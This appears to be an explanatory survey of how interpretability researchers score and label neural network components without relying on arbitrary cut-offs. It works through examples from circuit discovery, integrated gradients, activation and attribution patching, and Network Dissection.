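# Threshold-free methods for measuring the internal structure of neural networks

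## What does it mean to measure a network without thresholds?

Threshold-free methods measure the internal structure of a trained neural network in ways that do not depend on a single cut-off. A cut-off is a value above which the analyst counts a part of the network as active or important, and below which the analyst leaves it out.

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input:

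a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable constant and σ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ, called ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear transformation, as Athreya and Rosen explain in *HOLE* (2025), a study of the shape of activations.

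Most language models are transformers, which add a second kind of part, the attention head. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it has access to and adds in a mixture of information from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention heads and blocks of neurons as reading from and writing to a shared running total, the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons.

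Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The computer generates its random choices from a number called the random seed, which determines the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Networks trained from different seeds can perform about equally well but differ internally.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network turns inputs into outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the trained weights as carrying out algorithms, with different parts of the network handling different steps, and the researcher's job as describing what each part does. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent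 something in the input. A component is any part that researchers can study alone, such as a neuron, an attention head or a connection between them. A circuit is a subset of components that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour.

Engineers want such descriptions for practical reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Outside assessors have started to use the same tools. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI named four assessors in November 2026, and that one of them, the start-up Goodfire, plans to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour with an interpretability platform. There is also a legal reason,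 because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that such a filing is useful only if another analyst examining the same system with the same tool would reach a compatible account. Analysts can use numbers to make that comparison, provided the numbers depend more on the network than on who measured it.

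### Where hand-made choices enter

A cut-off is one example of a setting, which is any choice the analyst makes that the network does not determine. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) counts a neuron as active when the size of its activation exceeds 10⁻⁴ in one task and 10⁻⁷ in another. These values differ by a factor of 1,000, and the network may provide no basis for choosing between them. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes every nonzero activation of that neuron 1,000 times larger. A fixed cut-off can therefore class the neuron as silent in one version and active in the other.

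Importance scores also depend on a baseline. To find out how much a component matters, researchers usually replace its activation and watch the output. The baseline is the replacement value, which can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from some other input. Once every component has a score, researchers also decide how many of them make up the circuit. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, need a dictionary size and usually a penalty weight that controls how few features are active at once. Both the network and any tool that needs training also depend on a seed. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks learn, criticizes most circuit studies for looking at a single model, often at a single moment of its training, which leaves open whether another seed would have produced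 the same circuit.

Some cut-offs are definitions rather than numbers. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that in October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, put the figure at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Better AI tools account for part of the increase, and the definition used may account for part of it too. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely.

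### One measurement, two analysts

Suppose that a researcher has measured six components and that their shares of the total importance are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. One analyst drops everything below 0.05 and reports five components. Another drops everything below 0.12 and reports three. A common measure of agreement between two sets A and B is the Jaccard index, the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union:

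J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index, J, runs from 0 for sets with no members in common to 1 for identical sets. Here the overlap has three members and the union has five, so J = 3/5 = 0.6, even though both analysts used the same six numbers.

A cut-off does more harm when components' shares lie close to it. Cut-offs of 0.11 and 0.14 select the same three components, because no share falls between them. Cut-offs of 0.09 and 0.11 are closer together, but the first selects four components and the second selects three. Noise can also change the number selected when a share is near the cut-off. If a fresh sample of inputs moves the fifth component's share from 0.06 to 0.049, a change of about a hundredth, that component drops off the first analyst's list.

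Real disagreements can be far worse than 0.6. Mahale varied seven settings of circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections by the paper's count, using a standard task in which the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. All the values came from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a regulatory filing would contain. Two randomly drawn combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is located in early layers, and the next most common was that it is located in late layers.

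The cut-off causes only part of this disagreement. Standardising the cut-off rule alone still left 70.7% of pairs in disagreement. Among circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.5%. But size depended mostly on how the experiment replaced activations, which explained 78.8% of the variation in size, while the cut-off explained 4.1%. The study covers one model and one task, so the exact percentages may differ for others.

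### Four ways around an arbitrary cut-off

Researchers who map brain networks faced this problem earlier, because they also have to decide which measured connections are real. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (2026) states formally that replacing each connection strength with 1 if it exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise discards the strengths. In general, a summary of the original network can't be calculated from the same summary of the thresholded network, or vice versa. In cancer research, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that a decision may require categories, but the statistical analysis that precedes it does not.

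The simplest remedy is to keep the continuous values. *ConceptTracer* (2026) links neurons to concepts through normalised mutual information, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a neuron's activation and a concept's presence depend on each other, without classifying the neuron as on or off. The two analysts above could publish all six shares, or an effective count, which is a continuous measure of how many components share the total. However, weak values may be noise. Drakesmith, Caeyenberghs and colleagues (2015), in *Overcoming the effects of false positives and threshold bias*, added false connections to a model brain network and found that a single false connection significantly changed all four network measures they tried, even though those measures accounted for connection strength.

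Researchers can also compute the result at every cut-off in a range and take the area under the resulting curve. *Determinants of brain network resilience after stroke* uses the full range, from a network with no connections to one with all of them. *Nonlinear changes in delayed functional network topology in Alzheimer's disease* covers only networks that keep between 5% and 50% of connections, because below 5% most brain regions had lost all their connections. This method avoids relying on a single cut-off, but researchers must still choose the range. Drakesmith and colleagues warn that the area can hide a real effect that appears only in a narrow band of cut-offs.

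The weighting of the cut-offs needs as much care as the range. Let N(τ) be the number of components, out of the six, whose share exceeds the cut-off τ. The area under N(τ) from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, because each component adds to the count for every τ up to its own share and the shares add up to 1. It would be 1 for any network at all, so this particular area carries no information. Weight each cut-off by 2τ instead, and each component contributes the square of its share:

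∫₀¹ 2τ N(τ) dτ = 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.06² + 0.04² ≈ 0.26

That number is high when one component dominates and low when many share equally. In this case, integrating over all cut-offs is a way to keep the continuous values, though researchers still have to choose the weighting.

The AUC, a well-known threshold-free measure in machine learning, also contains a hidden weighting. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that when scores behave like true probabilities, the AUC averages the loss from errors over cut-offs, using weights set by the classifier's own scores. The statistician David Hand found this incoherent. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) compares it to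 choosing a measuring instrument according to the object being measured. Hand's replacement, the H measure, fixes the weights in advance, though the same paper concedes that no fully objective choice of weights exists.

An analyst can sometimes derive the cut-off from how bad each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues use a model that assigns a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss. If an item is a true positive with probability p, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from acting on it and (1 − c)p from ignoring it. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when p exceeds c, so the best cut-off is c itself. An engineer who thinks it nine times worse to miss a harmful component than to inspect a harmless one should inspect everything with a probability above 0.1. This argument needs real probabilities, so it doesn't apply to importance shares, because a share of 0.10 does not mean a 10%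 chance that the component matters. Brain researchers sometimes use a statistical principle instead and set the cut-off so that at most an estimated 5% of the connections they keep are false, but the 5% is itself a convention.

Even fairly arbitrary cut-offs can be useful if researchers commit to them early. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a numerical cut-off fixed before the analysis makes it clear when a claim has failed, whereas researchers could quietly weaken a vague claim to fit the data. This seems right. Committing early protects against wishful reading of the results, though the cut-off may still be badly placed.

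The remaining option is to show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of cut-offs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) defines specialised neurons as the 0.1% most strongly tied to a task and finds that tasks from the same domain share more of them than tasks from different domains. This pattern held when the analysis was repeated at cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%, with p below 0.0001 each time. However, same-domain overlap fell from 5.4 times cross-domain overlap at the strictest cut-off to 1.4 times at the loosest, so any single figure for the strength of the effect needs its cut-off stated beside it. In the example with six components, the first component matters most at every cut-off that leaves anything to compare, but the claim that three components matter holds only between 0.10 and 0.15.

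### Threshold-free, setting-free, stable, valid

A result is threshold-free if it does not depend on a single cut-off, either because it keeps the continuous values or because it covers all cut-offs. A result that uses one cut-off derived from costs is therefore not threshold-free, even though the cut-off is not arbitrary.

Threshold-free methods still require other choices. HOLE uses persistent homology, which connects activations that lie within a given distance of each other and tracks how clusters merge as that distance grows, so nobody has to pick a single distance. Athreya and Rosen still had to choose which layers to record and which inputs to run, and they decided to track clusters but not loops.

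Stability is how little a result changes when the data, the seed or the settings vary. To measure variation for a given setting, Barez and colleagues propose subtracting the smallest result from the largest and dividing by the average, so component counts of five and three give (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. A method with a cut-off can be stable over a range of cut-offs, such as 0.10 to 0.15, while a method with no hand-set cut-off can be very unstable. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies φ, a measure of how much a system's cause-and-effect structure depends on its parts being connected. The calculation uses one criterion to choose where to split the system, then reports a different quantity for that split. The paper proves that one family of networks divides into a group with φ below 0.273 bits and a group with φ above 0.870 bits, so a tiny change that moves a network across the border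 makes φ jump.

A result is valid if it describes what the network computes. A tool that always named the first three components on the list would earn a perfect Jaccard index but have no validity. Psychologists have long separated reliability from validity, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems. Interpretability papers use their terms less consistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity, a word that elsewhere means faithfulness to the model's real decision process. In practice, a method can also be reliable without being clearly valid. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades probing, which trains a simple classifier to read a property off the activations, as reproducible, but only as "maybe" falsifiable and "maybe"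 able to predict behaviour.

Even tests of stability require someone to choose settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the data, but stresses that this cutoff is tentative.

No method in use is free of all settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that every inference about a mechanism depends on how someone measured it. A researcher had to choose the inputs, the baseline and the output to watch before computing the six importance shares, even though the shares look like plain facts about a network. A measure computed from the weights alone doesn't require a choice of inputs, but it usually has the rescaling problem. The same function can have very different weights,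 so the analyst must decide how to normalise them.

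## How are parts of a network scored for importance?

An importance score measures how much an input or a component changes the network's output. The six shares in the earlier example would come from scores like these. Methods for scoring neurons and attention heads draw heavily on older methods for scoring inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Inputs are also the easier case, because a function of one input is enough to show the main difficulty.

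### Scoring the inputs

In a linear model, each coefficient gives the change in output per unit change in one input. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, measured at the input values the network received. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the inputs, gives all the slopes. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these methods, notes that gradient maps of images are usually noisy and may assign importance to irrelevant pixels.

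The gradient also has a more basic problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

If a network's output equals its input x until x reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that, then the slope at x = 2 is 0. The gradient therefore gives the input no importance there, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

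Their remedy is integrated gradients. The analyst picks a baseline input x′, averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, i is the index of one input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For the small network at x = 2 with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is their product, 1. With baseline 1, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. With baseline −1, the slope is 1 for two thirds of a path of length 3, so the score is 2. The score therefore depends on the choice of baseline, even though the method uses no cut-off.

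More computing power won't make the three answers agree. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). With only one input, its score is that difference, so any complete method would give the same three answers. The baseline is part of the question, so comparing the output at 2 with the output at 0 and comparing it with the output at 1 can give different answers that are both correct.

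Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. They concede that an image of pure noise would also qualify, and that the all-zero vector they use for text is not a valid input. Nielsen and colleagues list zero, a random number and the dataset average as options. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even in a photograph of a black cat, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula is zero wherever the input equals the baseline.

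Integrated gradients solve one problem from the previous section. They give the same input scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their weights differ, so rescaling a neuron's weights doesn't affect the scores as long as the function stays the same. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls this implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it also holds for SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, but not for DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the network layer by layer.

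Shapley values come from cost-sharing theory. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their real values one at a time, credits each input with the change it causes, and averages over every possible order. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Whichever input switches last causes the whole change, and each is last in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both methods use the same baseline and produce scores that add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective, which seems right. Their practical objection to Shapley values is that n inputs have n! orders, which is too many to compute for an image with 10,000 pixels. Analysts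 can sample the orders, but then the scores also depend on a random seed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

No one has a list of correct importance scores to check these methods against. A common substitute is the deletion test. The analyst resets the inputs to a baseline value one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plots the output as it falls. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring inputs first, so a larger area is better. Both areas are threshold-free because they cover every number of removed or added inputs.

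Suppose that three inputs contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to an output of 1. Deleting them from largest to smallest gives outputs of 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and an area under the curve of 0.33. The reverse order gives 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and an area of 0.67. So the test distinguishes good scores from bad ones when contributions add up. It can't resolve the disagreement over min(x₁, x₂), because deleting either input reduces the output to 0 and both orders give the same curve.

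The main objection to deletion is that it creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with a few hundred blackened pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may fall for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altering the data from those of a faulty network or a faulty scoring method, so they turned to axioms instead. Deletion also needs its own baseline value. A test that blackens pixels probably favours scores computed from a black baseline, in which case agreement between the test and the scores isn't very informative.

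A different kind of test scrambles the weights of one layer and checks whether the scores change, since scores that ignore the trained weights cannot explain what the network learned. To get a clear pass or fail, Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, count two saliency maps as different when their similarity is below 0.99. They took that value from human ratings of image quality, which is a reasonable source, but the test still depends on a threshold.

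### The SAM study

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much the other settings matter by running seven scoring methods on 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers, changing one setting at a time. The classifiers are now old, but the study is still a good catalogue of what can go wrong.

One method, LIME, hides random regions of an image and records how the output changes. Its maps often changed when only the random seed was different. Another method slides a square patch across the image. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank map because they never hid enough of the ball to change the output. With a ball 19 pixels wide, the region marked as important grew with the patch and ended up larger than the ball.

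Changing the patch width by one pixel barely altered the maps, but their accuracy at locating the object varied by about 10% of its mean. On the ordinary classifiers, location accuracy for an individual image had a standard deviation of about half its mean across the settings tested. Most papers reported accuracy averaged over the whole dataset, which did not reflect this sensitivity because better maps for some images can offset worse maps for others. Accuracy on individual images matters to a doctor, for example, who relies on the map for a single scan.

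Some of the instability came from the networks. Two of the four classifiers had been given extra training to ignore small changes to pixels, and the accuracy of their maps varied 2.4 times less on average. Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing was misleading in one case. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As the number of copies grew, the map for an ordinary classifier became easier to read but lost some of what was specific to that network, and it became up to 1.4 times more similar to the map for a different, specially trained one.

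### Patching: scoring the components

Researchers can change a component of a network directly and observe the effect. In patching, they run the network on one input but replace a single component's activation with its value from an altered ("counterfactual") input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from medical statistics. A drug may affect a patient directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. A neuron corresponds to the aspirin because the input affects it and it affects the output.

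Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". The language model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of that shift passes through one neuron, the researchers keep "nurse" in the prompt, set only that neuron to its value from the "man" prompt, and measure the ratio again. This is the neuron's indirect effect. Vig and colleagues report effects as proportional changes, but many later papers use a plain difference:

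I(n) = L(x | do(n ← n(x′))) − L(x)

L is the output measure, x is the original prompt, x′ is the counterfactual prompt, and "do" means that the researcher sets component n to the value it has on x′. The score has no cut-off. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the score, because the replacement value comes from the same neuron and is rescaled with it.

But the counterfactual prompt is itself a baseline. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "person" instead of "man" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly across the layers. The output measure changed along with the prompt, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison shows how much the apparent location of a behaviour can depend on the counterfactual prompt.

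Other replacement values also have problems. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats an earlier warning against setting activations to zero. Zero may lie outside a component's normal range, so using it can break the model even when the component is unimportant. This is the same objection raised against deletion curves, applied here to activations inside the network.

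A component's score also depends on whether the signs of its effects are dropped before or after averaging. If patching a component raises the output by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, its average effect is 0, but the average size of its effect is 1. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. Its fast estimate instead averages the absolute values, so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel.

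Patching is also slow. It requires a separate forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for each component on each prompt. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains that the computation therefore grows as n × k for n prompts and k components. Scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take about 32 million forward passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

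### Fast approximations

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between components and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the output z′ of every component.
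2. Run it on the original prompt and store the outputs z.
3. Run one backward pass on the original prompt to get the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of every component.
4. For each connection from a component u to a later component v, multiply the change in u's output by the gradient at v:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

EAP therefore scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. But it assumes the loss changes linearly, and it fails where the gradient failed earlier. In the one-ReLU network, moving the input from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but EAP estimates the change as (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

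Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be perfect), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Even so, ranking connections by their EAP scores recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than earlier automated methods did, measured by AUC averaged over three tasks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are imperfect too, so this result shows agreement with earlier researchers more than it proves correctness.

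Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts in m steps, computes the gradient at each blend, and uses the average:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))

Here s and s′ are the original and counterfactual prompts as lists of numbers, and k runs from 1 to m. Five steps were enough in practice. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores, always higher than EAP's. Circuits built from EAP-IG scores reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's circuits did. The number of connections to keep in a circuit is a separate choice.

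EAP-IG did better than EAP only among roughly the top 50 connections. Over the full list, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one, and EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller. The top connections are the ones that matter for finding circuits, but EAP-IG is less useful to someone who wants to publish every score, including the weak ones.

### What has improved since

Kramár and colleagues had already identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components, and proposed a fix for each. Attention may be saturated, so its slope is close to zero, or a component's direct and indirect effects may almost cancel, so a small error in one is larger than the total.

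Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a more general account. If patching changes an activation by δ, the error of the straight-line estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, describes how the output curves as the activation changes. They found that most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network downstream of the component. Curvature measured at the component itself had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.04), and correcting with that local value made the estimates worse. Their own correction computes the downstream curvature, either once or at several steps along the way from the old activation to the new one.

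The table gives each method's average error on the five attention heads or other components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The model has to name who receives something in the recipient task and complete a fact in the factual task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients (10 steps) | GIM |
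|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

The recipient task is now much easier to score accurately, including in a model with 8 billion parameters, although a single correction step in Pythia overshot badly. On factual completion, every method's scores are still far from accurate. GIM does worse than plain attribution patching in all five rows, but it was designed to find faithful circuits rather than to estimate single effects, and scoring methods with different targets may disagree.

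Even modest errors can move a component far down a ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 ranks 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, and the correction brings it up to 12th. To save time, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components whose estimated curvature is large relative to their score. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 on that ratio flags 40% of components and catches 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components have errors that large. The cut-off still affects which scores get corrected, but it does less harm than one that decides which components count as important.

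Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that the estimation errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a single prompt. They patch a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the remaining estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same running time on exact checks of the highest scores.

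Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. After learning each attention head's typical error from calibration prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75% to 79%, without exact patching on the new prompts. This is encouraging because the curvature correction helped least on factual completion, but the result applies to averages over many prompts, not to the single-prompt errors in the table. The calibration saves more computation than it uses only after a few thousand prompts. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that a circuit made of them will be faithful, because components can interact.

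These corrections bring the fast estimates closer to exact patching, but the exact scores can still change with the choice of counterfactual. Zhang and Wang tested their correction with activations replaced by zero or by values from random tokens or other prompts, and in most cases it removed 78% to 90% of the error. In Mahale's experiment, how activations were replaced affected circuit size far more than the cut-off did. Two analysts can compare their scores only if they used the same counterfactual prompts and output measure, and publishing both alongside the scores would take very little effort.

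## Can a neuron be given a meaning without deciding when it is on?

An importance score measures how much a neuron matters but not what it responds to. To give a neuron a meaning, researchers usually look for a human concept, such as "dog" or "wheel", that is present when the neuron is active and absent when it isn't. This seems to require deciding when the neuron counts as active.

### Network Dissection

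Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, turned this idea into a measurement for image classifiers. They merged several labelled image collections into a dataset with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. In these classifiers a neuron (or "unit") produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. The method works as follows:

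1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the value T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Stretch each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels where the activation is at least T.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that show each concept, and label the unit with the concept that overlaps most.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the Jaccard index applied to pixels. The intersections and the unions are each summed over all images before dividing. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU is above 0.04.

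The first of the two cut-offs is a percentage. This avoids the rescaling problem described earlier, because the same pixels stay in the top 0.5%. But it also means that every unit is "on" at exactly 0.5% of locations, whether it naturally responds to a rare object or to half of every picture.

The second cut-off, an IoU of 0.04, is stricter for larger concepts. The IoU of two regions can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them stays below 0.04, even if every marked pixel falls on the concept. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, about 42% of the marked area has to fall on the concept to reach the cut-off. For one that covers 0.5%, about 8% is enough.

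By the same arithmetic, a tight activation cut-off favours small objects and parts of objects, and a looser one would change the labels. If the unit marked 5% of the pixels instead, very large concepts such as sky could pass, but anything covering less than 0.2% of the pixels could not. The labels would shift towards large concepts even if the unit's preferences were the same at every level of activation.

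Zhou and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cutoff changed the number of detectors in every network, but the networks' ranking by number of detectors remained stable. Claims about which network has more detectors are therefore safer than claims about how many a network has.

They also checked the labels against people. In one network trained to recognise places or objects, raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, but for only 57 of the 96 in the first. The automatic labels mostly matched the human ones. Some differed without either being clearly wrong. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines", and it matched another to a chequered texture where people saw windows. The method can only choose from a fixed list of concepts, so a unit that responds to something missing from the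 list gets a low score.

Another experiment tested the method against a null model, a version of the network with the structure of interest destroyed. Zhou and colleagues replaced the units with random rotations, mixtures of the original units that carry the same information and classify images equally well. The rotated units were less interpretable. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something about individual units, because a method that found a concept in everything would have scored the mixtures just as highly.

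### Different labels at different strengths

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the top 0.5% of activations is a small part of what a neuron does. In their preliminary experiments, lowering the cut-off favoured some categories of label and penalised others. The effect also depended on whether they widened the range from the strongest activations downwards or from the weakest upwards. The network used several ranges of activation to reach its decisions, so the weaker activations were not just noise.

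La Rosa and colleagues' method sorts a neuron's nonzero activations into clusters by strength and finds the best label for each cluster separately. It builds on an earlier method, Compositional Explanations, in which a label can be a logical formula such as "cat OR dog" instead of a single concept. They found that some activations are unspecialised, meaning they don't correspond to any particular concept, and that some neurons show progressive specialisation, in which the concept narrows as the activation rises.

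If this is right, two analysts who use different cut-offs and get different labels may both be describing the neuron correctly, and their disagreement would come partly from the neuron itself. A single high cut-off could also lead an analyst to call a layer uninterpretable when its neurons have clear meanings at lower activations.

I would still expect some of the change in labels to be mechanical.

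The clusters mark different numbers of pixels, so the arithmetic above favours different concept sizes in each cluster. Comparing each cluster with the same number of randomly chosen pixels would help separate that effect from a real change in what the neuron responds to. The number of clusters also has to be chosen.

La Rosa and colleagues warn against relying on IoU alone, partly because a longer formula can raise it artificially. They suggest reporting several measures together, including these two:

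activation coverage = overlap / pixels the neuron marks

detection accuracy = overlap / pixels that show the concept

Suppose that a neuron marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 1,000, and 80 pixels belong to both. The IoU is low, at 80/1,020 or about 0.08. Activation coverage is 80/100, or 0.80, and detection accuracy is 80/1,000, or 0.08, so the neuron responds mostly to the concept but misses most of it. Another test hides everything in the image except the concept and checks whether the neuron's activations stay similar. A neuron is less likely to pass this test by coincidence, because one that actually responds to the sky behind aeroplanes should change its activations when the sky is hidden.

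### Ranking images instead of cutting them off

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, avoid the activation cut-off altogether. Their method, INVERT, reduces a neuron's response to one number per image, usually the average over the grid. It then asks how well that number separates images that show a concept from images that don't, using the AUC:

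AUC(f, c) = number of pairs with f(x) < f(y) / (n₀ × n₁)

Here f is the neuron's activation, x is any of the n₀ images without the concept, and y is any of the n₁ images with it. The AUC is 1 if every image with the concept activates the neuron more than every image without it, and about 0.5 if the concept makes no difference. Only the order of the activations matters, so rescaling them has no effect. INVERT also needs only a label for each image, not outlines of objects.

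Like Compositional Explanations, INVERT can combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try, so INVERT keeps a few of the best short ones and extends them step by step.

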